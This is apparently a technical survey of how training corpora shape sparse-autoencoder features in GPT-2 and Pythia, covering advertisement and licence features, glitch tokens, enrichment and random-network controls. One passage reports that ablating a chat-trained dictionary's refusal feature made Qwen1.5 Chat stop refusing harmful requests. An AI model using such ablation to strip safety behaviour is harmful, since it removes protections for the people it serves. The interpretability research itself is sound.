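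Even at 30 tokens per copy, the Xcode file would make up only about one in 2.5 million of the Pile's 286 billion tokens. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, the threshold for getting a feature in the public Pythia-70M dictionaries would be near one in 33,000. A single duplicated file is therefore unlikely to get its own feature, although thousands of similar files might share one.

Counting exact duplicates misses files that are similar but not identical. The Unity game engine, for example, writes a metadata file with a unique identifier for each item in a game, so no two files have the same hash. Elazar and colleagues found these files by looking at document lengths. The distribution of lengths is normally smooth, and a spike at one length often means that a program wrote the documents or cut them short. In the Pile, they used such spikes to find the Unity files, image placeholders from medical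 journals, and mathematics problems cut off at 8,194 characters, which make up nearly 1% of all documents. The only spike in OpenWebText was at 100,000 characters, where its makers had split longer documents.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that find more duplicated text. The first sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which places repeated passages next to each other, then finds matches of at least 50 tokens. The second compares documents by their overlapping five-token sequences and checks likely matches by counting the edits needed to turn one document into the other.

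Lee and colleagues applied both methods to C4, a large web corpus whose makers had already removed duplicates. In C4, 3.04% of documents were near-duplicates and 7.18% of tokens belonged to a repeated passage. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figures were 13.63% and 19.4%. Lee and colleagues did not study OpenWebText or the Pile. OpenWebText probably has fewer near-duplicates than RealNews, because its makers compared whole documents when removing duplicates, while the makers of RealNews compared only the first 100 characters.

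Neither comparing documents by their five-token sequences nor searching for repeated 50-token passages would find a "Continue reading" line. If two 1,000-token articles share only a 10-token line, they have six five-token sequences in common out of almost 2,000, a similarity of 0.003. The line is also too short for the 50-token search. A corpus with no duplicate documents can therefore still contain the same line thousands of times.

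Finding such lines requires counting short sequences directly. Elazar and colleagues counted sequences of ten tokens. The most common one in the Pile is a row of ten dashes, while C4's list includes a line from blog templates, "You can follow any responses to this entry through". Gao and colleagues, who built the Pile partly from the web archive Common Crawl, counted 13-token sequences in that archive. Rows of dashes, asterisks and exclamation marks were the most common, with up to 11 million occurrences. Broken HTML, menus from forum software (about 180,000 occurrences) and Amazon advertising text were further down the list. These counts don't measure how much of this material remained in the Pile after filtering.

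To find features specific to a repeated string, a researcher runs the model on many documents that contain the string and lists the features active on most of the copies. The researcher then checks how often each feature is active in other text. This step is essential because the list can include general features, such as one for full stops, which will be active on every copy of a notice that contains a full stop.

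### Starting from the dictionary

The search from the other end uses enrichment, which measures how much more common a kind of text is where a feature is active than in the corpus as a whole:

$$E = \frac{P(\text{context} \mid \text{active})}{P(\text{context})}$$

Bricken and colleagues published the numbers needed to calculate it for one feature in their 4,096-feature dictionary, which is active mainly on Arabic script. They could identify such text automatically because its characters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so its enrichment is 0.81 / 0.0013, or about 620. It rises with the strength of the activation:

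| Tokens counted | Share in Arabic script | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.13% | 1 |
| Feature barely active | 25% | about 190 |
| Feature active at any strength | 81% | about 620 |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 750 |

The highest possible value is 1 / 0.0013, or about 770, which a feature would reach if it were active only on Arabic script.

For a Pythia dictionary, the obvious contexts are the Pile's 22 components, because every document is labeled with its source. Enrichment is not directly comparable between components, because its maximum is much lower for a common component. The shares must also be in tokens, but the Pile's published shares are in bytes. Gao and colleagues report 0.44 tokens per byte for GitHub and 0.23 for the web pages in Pile-CC. GitHub supplies 7.6% of the Pile's bytes but, at those ratios, roughly 12% of its tokens, so a feature active only on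 GitHub text would have an enrichment of about 8. A feature active only on patents could reach about 37. The exact shares depend on the tokenizer, so they need recounting for the model under study.

Both probabilities must also come from the same text. The dictionary was trained on the deduplicated Pile, but Neuronpedia draws its Pythia examples from a version of the Pile without the copyrighted material. Code and court opinions presumably make up a larger share of that version, so dividing by their share of the training corpus would overstate their enrichment.

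OpenWebText is harder to search this way because its documents aren't labeled by source. Elazar and colleagues list it as containing only text and an identifier, with no web addresses. To calculate enrichment by web domain, a researcher would have to run GPT-2 on another corpus that records addresses, such as C4. That would take a lot of text, because no domain supplies as much as 0.05% of C4's pages. Broad contexts such as "scraped web page" don't help either, because OpenWebText consists entirely of scraped web pages and every feature, including the advertisement feature, therefore has an enrichment of exactly 1. A narrower context, such as "within 20 tokens of the word *Advertisement*", would distinguish the advertisement feature from the others.

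High enrichment makes a feature a candidate but does not prove that it is corpus-specific, because enrichment measures how selective a feature is within one corpus. Arabic script appears in almost any large collection of web text, and the Pile hardly over-represents it at 0.13% of tokens. A feature for Arabic is useful to any model that learns to predict Arabic, and it would be just as selective if every other corpus contained the same share of Arabic.

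Enrichment also doesn't measure how much of the context a feature covers. The Arabic feature was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-" (the equivalent of "the"), where a different Arabic feature was active. A feature could be active on only one phrase in one court opinion and still have the maximum enrichment for court opinions. Coverage, the share of the context's tokens on which the feature is active, is therefore worth reporting too. High enrichment with low coverage suggests that the feature's trigger is narrower than the context.

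### Candidates by kind

Five features from Neuronpedia illustrate the two most familiar kinds: legal notices, and the menus, labels and links around an article on a web page. The GPT-2 features come from Bloom's dictionaries, and the Pythia ones from a dictionary for Pythia-70M-deduped.

| Text on which the feature seems to be active | Model and layer | Activation frequency | Some of the tokens it raises most |
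|---|---|---|---|
| Text below an advertisement | GPT-2, layer 7 | 0.011% | advertisement, Thumbnails, slideshow, Pinterest |
| Advertisements and site notices | GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.059% | Advertisement, Alert, RELATED, SPONSORED, Newsletter |
| Copyright notices | GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.037% | Tags, Comments, rows of dashes |
| Permissions in software licences | Pythia, layer 2 | 0.138% | hereby, rights, harmless, Permission, grant |
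| References to licences | Pythia, layer 2 | 0.060% | Appeal, Agreement |

The layer 11 advertisement feature on Neuronpedia also raises the logits of "Getty" and "Photo", presumably because photo credits sit among the advertisements on news pages. It raises many of the same words as the layer 9 advertisement feature, and the two may well be one pattern seen at two depths of the residual stream. If so, adding up the advertisement features in all 12 dictionaries would overstate how much GPT-2 learned about advertising.

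**Legal and licence notices.** The first licence feature raises "Permission", "hereby", "rights" and "Harmless". The first three occur in the MIT licence, one of the most common in open-source code. "Harmless" does not, and is more typical of contract clauses in which one party agrees to cover another's losses, so the feature's Neuronpedia label may be too narrow in mentioning only software licences. The second licence feature raises "Appeal" and "Agreement". Its Neuronpedia label, "references to licenses or license-related terms", could cover driving licences as well as software licences. The GPT-2 copyright feature has two Neuronpedia labels that agree, which is some reassurance, though models wrote both from example passages.

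Bricken and colleagues found a group of features for IRC, an old text-chat system. Together they can produce a username in angle brackets followed by a casual remark about Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The researchers took this as a sign that the Pile contains a lot of Linux chat, which it does, since Ubuntu IRC is one of its components. The group is a strong candidate because few other corpora would include Linux support channels as a separate source.

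**DNA.** The same dictionary has one feature for long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. To test it, Bricken and colleagues wrote a rule that estimates how likely a string is to be a DNA sequence. The rule uses two or more tokens at a time because a single token such as "CAT" may just be a word. The estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the feature's activations. Where they differed, the feature was usually right. It was active on sequences with spaces between the triplets, which the rule did not count as DNA, and on the prefix 5'-, which introduces a sequence but is not part of it. The DNA sequences in the Pile probably come from biomedical papers and patents, but other scientific corpora would contain them too.

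**LaTeX and code.** Bricken and colleagues also report features for mathematical prose, HTML, hexadecimal strings, base64 and journal names in citations. Formats like these are easy to find with a simple rule, but the rule can be too broad. Their base64 rule had a correlation of only 0.38 with the main base64 feature, mostly because it also matched hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature.

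Code headers need separate treatment because they are mostly English. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to particular programming languages, skipping the first 50 tokens of each file to avoid licences and other boilerplate. Researchers looking for header features could instead compare those 50 tokens with the rest of the file.

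### Neurons that identify a component of the Pile

Gurnee and colleagues also found single neurons in Pythia models that distinguish components of the Pile. They took 8,413 passages from nine components, including GitHub, FreeLaw, Wikipedia and patents, and averaged each neuron's activation over each passage. They trained simple classifiers to predict each passage's component from the average activations of one or a few neurons.

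One neuron was active almost exclusively on documents from the US patent office. Others responded to French or to code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron, in the 1-billion-parameter model, was active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons serve partly to distinguish these contexts, since the same token leads to different continuations in different kinds of text.

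Fixing one of these neurons at zero made the model's predictions worse on the matching text and hardly changed them elsewhere. Removing one neuron this way raised the loss on French passages by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

The patent neuron seems to result directly from how EleutherAI assembled the Pile, but patents have a distinctive style wherever they appear, so a model trained on a general web scrape with enough patents might learn the same neuron. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their language neurons. All the passages for these neurons came from European Parliament proceedings, so a classifier could have picked up a style or topic instead of the language. They also note that every model they studied had the same training data.

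The method also works for dictionary features, using feature activations instead of neuron activations. It complements enrichment because averaging over a passage finds features that are weakly active throughout a document, which a list of the strongest activations might leave out.

### How the search misleads

The simplest search is to type "advertisement" into a list of feature labels. This works only if the label mentions advertisements. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled the layer 7 feature in the table above "information or content below advertisements in a text". GPT-4o-mini labelled the same feature "references to layered content or additional information following a main topic", according to Neuronpedia. Anyone who saw only the second label would think the feature was a general one for how texts are organised. The tokens it raises, such as "Thumbnails" and "slideshow", suggest a much narrower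 feature. Searching by these tokens or by enrichment would find the feature under either label.

Example passages can mislead even without a label. Bricken and colleagues observed that many neurons that respond to several unrelated things appear to respond to only one when people look only at the strongest activations. To grade features and neurons, they therefore divided each one's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Strong activations alone would suggest that the Arabic feature is active almost only on Arabic script, but three-quarters of the tokens on which it is barely active are not in Arabic script.

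The top examples also change with the amount of text searched. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia-70M that was active on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors", in 300 million tokens of the Pile's test set. In 10 billion tokens of the Pile's training set, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 could easily conclude that the neuron reflected a quirk of German text in the Pile.

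Artificially balanced test sets cause a subtler error. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of ArXiv papers with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.) But in the raw counts, titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and section headings accounted for the rest.

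Enrichment should be measured on text in its natural proportions, because a balanced test set can make a feature look more specific to titles than it is. Suppose that one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, and that a feature is active on every title token and on 0.2% of other tokens. In a test set with equal numbers of title and non-title tokens, 99.8% of the feature's activations are on titles. In ordinary text, where non-title tokens are 999 times as common, only about a third are.

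Small samples are a particular problem for rare features. Neuronpedia's text sample for each of Bloom's dictionaries has only about 3.1 million tokens. The layer 7 feature would be active on about 350 of these, which is enough to work with. A feature active on one token in a million would appear about three times, possibly all in the same document. Even if its activations were scattered at random, the sample would have a 4% chance of containing none.

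Bricken and colleagues checked their 4,096 features on 100 million examples. They found 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million and another 168 that were never active, and excluded both groups from further analysis. Some features for single memorised phrases could activate rarely enough to fall into the first group.

Rare features also produce false candidates. A feature that activates only three times, all in one patent, has the maximum enrichment for patents, although anything in that document could be the cause. With 32,768 features and 22 corpus components, there are about 720,000 ratios, so many will be high by chance. Counting the documents in which a feature is active, as well as the tokens, removes the worst cases, and recalculating the ratio on fresh text removes most of the others.

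Even a larger random sample may contain too few of a feature's rare uses to reveal them. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking for strong activations in text where the supposed trigger should be absent. Their French neuron was also active on French names in text in other languages. For the advertisement feature, this would mean searching novels or court opinions, which have no ad labels between paragraphs.

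## Tracing a feature to the corpus responsible

Text influences a dictionary at four points: when developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary, when they train the model, when researchers train the dictionary, and when a website picks the passages to display. To find out which of these is responsible for a feature, researchers can change the text at one point and keep it the same at the other three.

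| Where text enters | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M-deduped | Swap that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer's vocabulary | Text that OpenAI never released | The Pile | Retrain the model with another vocabulary |
| Model's corpus | WebText | Deduplicated Pile | Retrain the model on other text |
| Dictionary's corpus | OpenWebText | Deduplicated Pile | Retrain the dictionary on other text |
| Display corpus | OpenWebText | The Pile without five of its components | Run the same dictionary on other text |

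Running an existing dictionary on new text requires no training, and Bloom trained a dictionary for GPT-2 small in about three hours. Changing the vocabulary or the model's corpus requires far more training, because it involves a new language model as well as a new dictionary.

Each point of entry can cause a different quirk. An odd vocabulary can produce features for tokens that the model rarely saw in training. The model's corpus can teach it a pattern that other models never learn, such as where ad labels fall on a news page. The dictionary's corpus can add a feature for text that had little influence on the model, or leave out a concept that the model uses. The display corpus can't change a feature, but it can mislead people about what the feature represents.

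GPT-2's dictionary was trained on OpenWebText, and its Neuronpedia examples come from the same corpus, which can hide a quirk of OpenWebText. If OpenWebText contains some kind of page clutter that OpenAI removed from WebText, the dictionary could have a feature for it. The feature's Neuronpedia page would then show many convincing examples, with no sign that GPT-2 had never trained on such clutter.

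### The display corpus

The Pythia dictionaries have the opposite problem, because their display corpus lacks some of the text they were trained on. Neuronpedia draws its passages from a version of the Pile that, according to Hugging Face's *Pile Uncopyrighted* page, omits Books3, BookCorpus2, OpenSubtitles, YoutubeSubtitles and OpenWebText2. Together these make up 25% of the Pile by bytes, so every remaining component's share rises by about a third.

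Suppose a Pythia feature is active on casual spoken dialogue, which appeared in the training data for both the model and the dictionary mostly in film subtitles and modern novels. The display corpus contains neither. The strongest examples might then come from the pre-1919 novels in the Gutenberg component, and a reader could easily conclude that the feature tracks old-fashioned dialogue. The feature's listed activation frequency would also be too low.

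Running the same dictionary on subtitles would expose the mistake. This is worth doing before any other swap, because tracing the origin of a misdescribed feature is pointless.

### Leftover tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary

Developers fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, often using a separate, smaller sample of text. A string that is common in that sample gets its own token even if it almost never appears in the model's training data.

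GPT-2's vocabulary contains some well-known examples, now called glitch tokens because they can make a model behave erratically. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins describe noticing them in January 2023 while grouping the vectors that represent GPT-2's tokens. The glitch tokens were closest to the average of all the vectors. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space.

*SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces many of these tokens to their sources. Several are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever-larger whole numbers. The token " davidjl" probably comes from a member with 163,477 posts there (Willison, 2023, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*). Other tokens come from the product data of an online shop ("quickShip", "inventoryQuantity"), Minecraft logs, and the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

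Some odd tokens are left over from the tokenizer's merging process and don't come from strange documents. The token " practition", for example, is a step in the merging that produces " practitioner". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* found the same fragment in the tokenizers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it can't be peculiar to GPT-2's text.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for such tokens in many models. They first ranked each model's tokens by how untrained their vectors looked. They then took the most suspicious 2% and gave the model repetitive prompts that would make it very likely to produce a normal token. If the model never gave the token a probability of even 1%, they counted it as under-trained. Four of their models show how the vocabulary and the model's corpus interact:

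| Model | Text behind the vocabulary | Model's corpus | Under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | OpenAI's | WebText | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J | OpenAI's | The Pile | 200 of 999 |
| Pythia | The Pile | The Pile | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo | The Pile | Dolma, another large mixed corpus | 178 of 993 |

GPT-J and Pythia differ mainly in vocabulary, since both trained on the Pile and the versions tested are of similar size. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary, has 200 under-trained tokens, while Pythia, whose vocabulary was built from the Pile, has 14. OLMo uses the Pile vocabulary but trained on a different corpus, and its count is almost as high as GPT-J's. So the problem comes from a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. For example, Land and Bartolo confirmed the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J but not in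 GPT-2, whose vocabulary made it famous.

Under-trained tokens can also distort a feature's logit weights. Land and Bartolo explain that tokens that are never the correct next token receive similar updates throughout training, so their output vectors come to share a direction. A feature that points partly along that direction raises all of their scores. GPT-2's under-trained tokens include some non-English ones, which may be why pieces of Chinese and Japanese characters are among the tokens its advertisement feature raises.

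A Pythia-70M-deduped feature that Neuronpedia labels "phrases related to licensing or permissions" may be a similar case. The ten tokens it raises most are all single bytes, which the tokenizer uses to spell out less common characters. Single-byte tokens are common among untrained tokens. If this explanation is right, the list reflects the tokenizer and is unrelated to licences. This remains a guess until someone measures how closely these features align with the shared direction.

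The tokenizer's vocabulary can also affect what a feature detects. For example, the base64 feature for digits depends on how the tokenizer merges numbers. An easy partial test is to spell the same string with smaller tokens and check whether the feature still activates. If it activates only on the original token, it probably depends partly on the vocabulary, although the model may just be unfamiliar with the new spelling.

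### Changing only the dictionary's corpus

The most direct evidence on the effect of the dictionary's corpus is in *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (Cho, 2025), which trains 73 dictionaries for GPT-2 small. The standard dictionary covers layer 8 and has 12,288 features, of which 16 are active per token ($k = 16$). All the dictionaries use the same language model, so the model's vocabulary and training corpus can't explain differences between them.

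To compare two dictionaries, Cho takes the direction $d_i$ of each feature in one and finds the most similar direction $d'_j$ in the other:

$$m_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

This quantity, the cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Cho counts a feature as shared if $m_i$ is above 0.7, which allows the two directions to be up to about 46 degrees apart. This threshold is loose, but a match above it is very unlikely to arise by chance, since the best match among 12,288 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would rarely reach even 0.2.

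Some features fail to match even when two dictionaries are trained on identical text, because training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Comparing two dictionaries that differ only in their seed therefore gives a baseline for how many features fail to match.

| Difference between the two dictionaries | Shared features |
|---|---|
| Seed only, both on TinyStories | 56% |
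| Seed only, both on OpenWebText | 55% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

RedPajama is an open collection of web pages, code, books and papers. TinyStories consists of short, simple children's stories written by language models. It differs from the other three corpora far more than they differ from each other, and the lowest match rates all involve it.

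Changing the training text also changed the features more than changing most other settings did. On OpenWebText, dictionaries with different rules for choosing the active features shared 54–60% of their features, and a dictionary with 16 active features per token shared 43% with one that had 64.

Cho trained the Pile and RedPajama dictionaries with only one seed, so comparisons between them keep the starting weights fixed and change the text. Sharing starting weights should, if anything, make matches easier to find, so the drop from 55% to 24% is good evidence that the training corpus affects which features a dictionary contains.

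Out of every 100 OpenWebText features, 76 had no match in the RedPajama dictionary, but 45 had no match when only the seed changed. Changing the text therefore adds roughly 31 unmatched features per 100, and the match rates don't show which 31. A researcher who found no RedPajama counterpart for an advertisement feature would have learned very little from that comparison about whether the feature is specific to OpenWebText.

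Even the figure of 31 depends on a baseline that could be better. Cho did not train two dictionaries with the same seed on separate halves of OpenWebText, a comparison that would show how many features change when the passages are new but the kind of text is the same.

The matching rule also inflates the numbers, as Cho acknowledges, because it lets several features in one dictionary match the same feature in the other. For example, in one size comparison, 25.56% of the features in a 12,288-feature dictionary had a match in a 3,072-feature dictionary. That is 3,141 features, more than the smaller dictionary contains.

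Cho also did not check what the unmatched features mean. Some may respond to web-page clutter that RedPajama lacks. Others may be ordinary features that the second dictionary splits into narrower ones or combines with a similar one. Reconstruction results suggest that many are of this second kind. Dictionaries trained on one web corpus reconstruct activations from another fairly well, although their errors are two to three times as large as on their own text. Both dictionaries apparently capture much of the same information but divide it differently among their features.

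Short training may lower the match rates further. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that features keep becoming more reproducible as training continues on more activations, whereas good reconstruction requires much less data. In one of the GPT-2 runs, only about 70% of features matched between 100 million and 400 million training tokens, although the loss hardly changed. A low match rate between two corpora may therefore partly reflect incomplete training. All of these results come from one small model, mostly at one layer.

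The table omits a comparison between OpenWebText and the Pile. Cho left it out on the mistaken grounds that OpenWebText is a subset of the Pile, which contains OpenWebText2 instead. OpenWebText and OpenWebText2 probably share many pages, which would be a fair reason for caution. But these experiments used a version of the Pile without copyrighted material, from which OpenWebText2 had been removed. The comparison would have been useful because it would have set the text usually used to train GPT-2 dictionaries against a corpus with much less of the same material.

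### When the dictionary misses what the model knows

Match rates measure whether features recur, not whether a dictionary captures what the model does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested whether dictionaries do this, using a task that GPT-2 small performs well. Each sentence introduces two people, say Anna and Tom, and stops just before naming the person Tom hands something to. The model should predict "Anna". Earlier research had identified the parts of the network most responsible for the model's predictions on this task.

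The researchers trained one set of dictionaries on activations from such sentences alone and another on activations from OpenWebText. They then replaced the real activations in the relevant parts of the network with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name to the repeated one. The dictionaries trained on the task's sentences preserved the preference well, but the OpenWebText dictionaries did not. The ranking was the same in a second test, which kept only the part of each activation that the dictionary had failed to capture.

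Makelov and colleagues suggest that the task's own sentences are simply a much better fit for the task. GPT-2 is the same in both cases, so the poor result for the OpenWebText dictionaries doesn't mean that the model lacks the ability. Both kinds of dictionary also contained features with clear interpretations, such as one for a particular name in a particular role. A dictionary can therefore look sensible feature by feature and still lose information that the model needs. (The paper calls OpenWebText GPT-2's pre-training dataset, but even the broader dictionaries did not train on the model's own corpus.)

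Researchers found a clearer case of a missing concept, refusal, in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features with identical settings, each on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile without copyrighted material, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Refusal has a known direction in the model's activations, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

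A single feature from the chat dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction about as well as 32 features from the Pile dictionary. Removing the chat dictionary's closest feature from the model's activations made the model stop refusing harmful requests, slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. The Pile dictionary's closest feature was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred, so it seemed to represent harm in general.

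This is what we would expect from the frequency argument. The Pile contains plenty of text about violence but few instructions to a chatbot to help with it, so a feature for refusing such instructions would barely reduce the dictionary's error. The problem was only slightly visible in general scores. On chat text, the Pile dictionary explained 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary.

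The same researchers also trained two more dictionaries on Qwen before its chat training. The one trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the dictionary trained on the chat model with text from the Pile. For this concept, the dictionary's corpus mattered more than whether the model had been trained to chat. The experiment covers one small model, with one dictionary for each combination, so it is unknown how much of the difference a change of seed alone would produce.

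Missing a concept is arguably a less serious error than learning a feature only because the dictionary's corpus is full of some phrase. A missed concept's direction is still in the model, and a better dictionary may find it. The corpus-specific feature makes it look as if the model has a concept that it may never use. Adding more of a particular kind of text reduces the number of missed concepts but could increase the number of corpus-specific features.

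One proposed solution is to avoid outside text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had each model write the training text for its own dictionary, prompted only with the marker that begins a document. They expected the resulting features to be more stable across seeds, on the theory that unfamiliar text leads a dictionary to learn spurious features. For Pythia-2.8B, 29% of features matched across seeds with self-written text, against 13–22% with three instruction datasets, a kind of text the Pythia models had not been trained to handle. Self-written text showed no such advantage over ordinary web text. For GPT-2, 53% of features matched with self-written text, 54% with the Pile and 52% with FineWeb, a large web corpus. In four newer models, self-written text did worse than both. The samples may have been too narrow, since the first tokens of GPT-2's documents covered only 21%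 of its vocabulary. Self-written text also can't remove the influence of the model's own corpus. If GPT-2 learned from WebText to interrupt articles with "Advertisement", it will do the same in its own writing, and the dictionary will probably learn a feature for it.

### Tracing the advertisement feature

The swaps work best when those that need the fewest resources come first. For GPT-2's advertisement feature, the first step is to run the existing dictionary on text from another corpus, such as C4. If the feature is active on interruptions of all kinds, its label is too narrow, and the search for a source should start again with a better description.

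The next step is to retrain the dictionary on another corpus, using several seeds per corpus to measure how often the feature appears with each. If a feature with nearly the same direction keeps appearing in dictionaries trained on C4, OpenWebText's method of extracting pages is unlikely to be the cause.

If the feature disappears, the result is harder to interpret. A corpus of novels would give the dictionary no ad labels to reconstruct, so the feature would probably vanish even if GPT-2 used it constantly. Deleting every ad label from OpenWebText and retraining would have the same problem. The new corpus needs to contain ad labels at about the same rate as OpenWebText, but the rest of its text should be different.

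An easier way to get evidence about the model's corpus is to count how often "Advertisement" interrupts articles in OpenAI's published samples of GPT-2's output and of WebText. If the rate is similar in the generated and real articles, GPT-2 must have learned the pattern from WebText, whatever text the dictionary was trained on. The count would still not show that GPT-2 uses this particular feature to produce the interruptions.

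## Testing whether the trained model uses the feature

A sparse autoencoder learns only from a model's activations, which depend on both the text and what the model does with it. A pattern in the text can therefore appear in the activations even if the model learned nothing about it in training. The dictionary may then contain an easily labelled feature that describes the text but plays no part in the model's predictions. Retraining the dictionary on another corpus won't expose such a feature if both corpora contain the pattern.

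To test whether the trained model uses a feature, researchers can train a dictionary on a network with random weights and see whether the feature still appears. They can also change the feature's activation in the trained model and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models. The study appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It compares five versions of each model:

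- the ordinary trained model
- the model at step 0, with its starting weights and no training
- a model with random weights, drawn so that each weight matrix keeps the mean and variance it had after training
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and its trained output matrix
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector every time a token occurs, so that no token looks the same twice

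Each dictionary was trained on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, with 64 features per activation dimension and 32 features active per token. For Pythia-70M, that gives 32,768 features, as many as in the public dictionaries.

The researchers then scored 100 random features from each dictionary with a method called fuzzing. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from its strongest examples. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and, using only the explanation, judged whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

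Features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, and both scored far better than the noise control. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for the random and trained networks. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues used a billion training tokens for two of the models, and when they varied the size and sparsity of the dictionaries for another. A high average interpretability score is therefore not evidence that a model learned the features in its dictionary.

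The examples suggest why the scores are so close. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature is active on "papers" and another on "trainers". Such single-token features are easy to explain and score, but their labels can make them look more sophisticated than they are. For example, one feature from a random network is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", yet its machine-written explanation describes nouns for people or entities that have authority over something.

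An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the result. The dictionary contained many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

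Their automated scores nevertheless agree with the later study, since the median feature scored higher in the shuffled model than in the trained one. This is because the shuffled model had more single-token features, and they were purer, remaining active on the same token even at their weakest. Among all other features, the trained model's scored higher. The two studies therefore differ more in how much weight they give an average score than in their findings.

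Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why a random network yields such tidy features. The first is that the text itself already has the structure that a dictionary looks for. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of underlying features, few of them present at once, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by any random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

This is the same list $z$ with new directions, so a dictionary can still recover it. The second possible reason is that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were. One test compared artificial data built from sparse features with Gaussian noise. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the sparse-feature data with far fewer active units, but the difference nearly disappeared after both had passed through a small random network. The researchers found some support for each explanation and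 did not settle which matters more. If the first explanation is right, the features of an untrained network come largely from the dictionary's corpus.

### Token entropy

One measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues took each feature's strongest examples and added up its activation on every distinct token. Let $p_i(v)$ be the share of feature $i$'s total activation that falls on token $v$. The feature's token entropy is

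$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\,\log_2 p_i(v)$$

A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses a variant that counts every active position equally, which gives weak activations more influence.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. It was generally lower in the random networks, whose features did not become more complex with depth. The noise control had high entropy throughout, because its features were active on no consistent set of tokens. High entropy alone therefore does not show that a feature was learned.

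Combining entropy with how well features match their explanations works better. At the 6.9-billion-parameter size, the random networks' features became harder to explain as their entropy rose. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations.

A feature with low entropy can still have been learned. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that 30–78% of the top-ranked features in trained models depended heavily on a few tokens, with the share varying by model, layer and dataset. A feature for the word "reading" after "Continue" would also have an entropy near 0, but a network must learn to distinguish "reading" in that phrase from "reading" elsewhere.

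### Applying the control to one feature

An average over 100 features is weak evidence about any one of them. To test a single feature, a researcher can start with a rule that marks the text the feature supposedly detects, such as every token inside a licence header, and compute the correlation between the rule and the feature's activations. Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 for their Arabic-script feature over 40 million tokens.

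The researcher then makes several randomised copies of the model, trains a dictionary on each with the same text and settings, and finds the feature in each dictionary that best matches the rule. If $b$ of the $N$ random networks do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + N}$$

Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 random networks. At Bloom's three hours per dictionary, training one dictionary for each network takes 57 hours for a single layer. The same dictionaries can be used to test every feature in that layer, although testing many features requires a stricter threshold.

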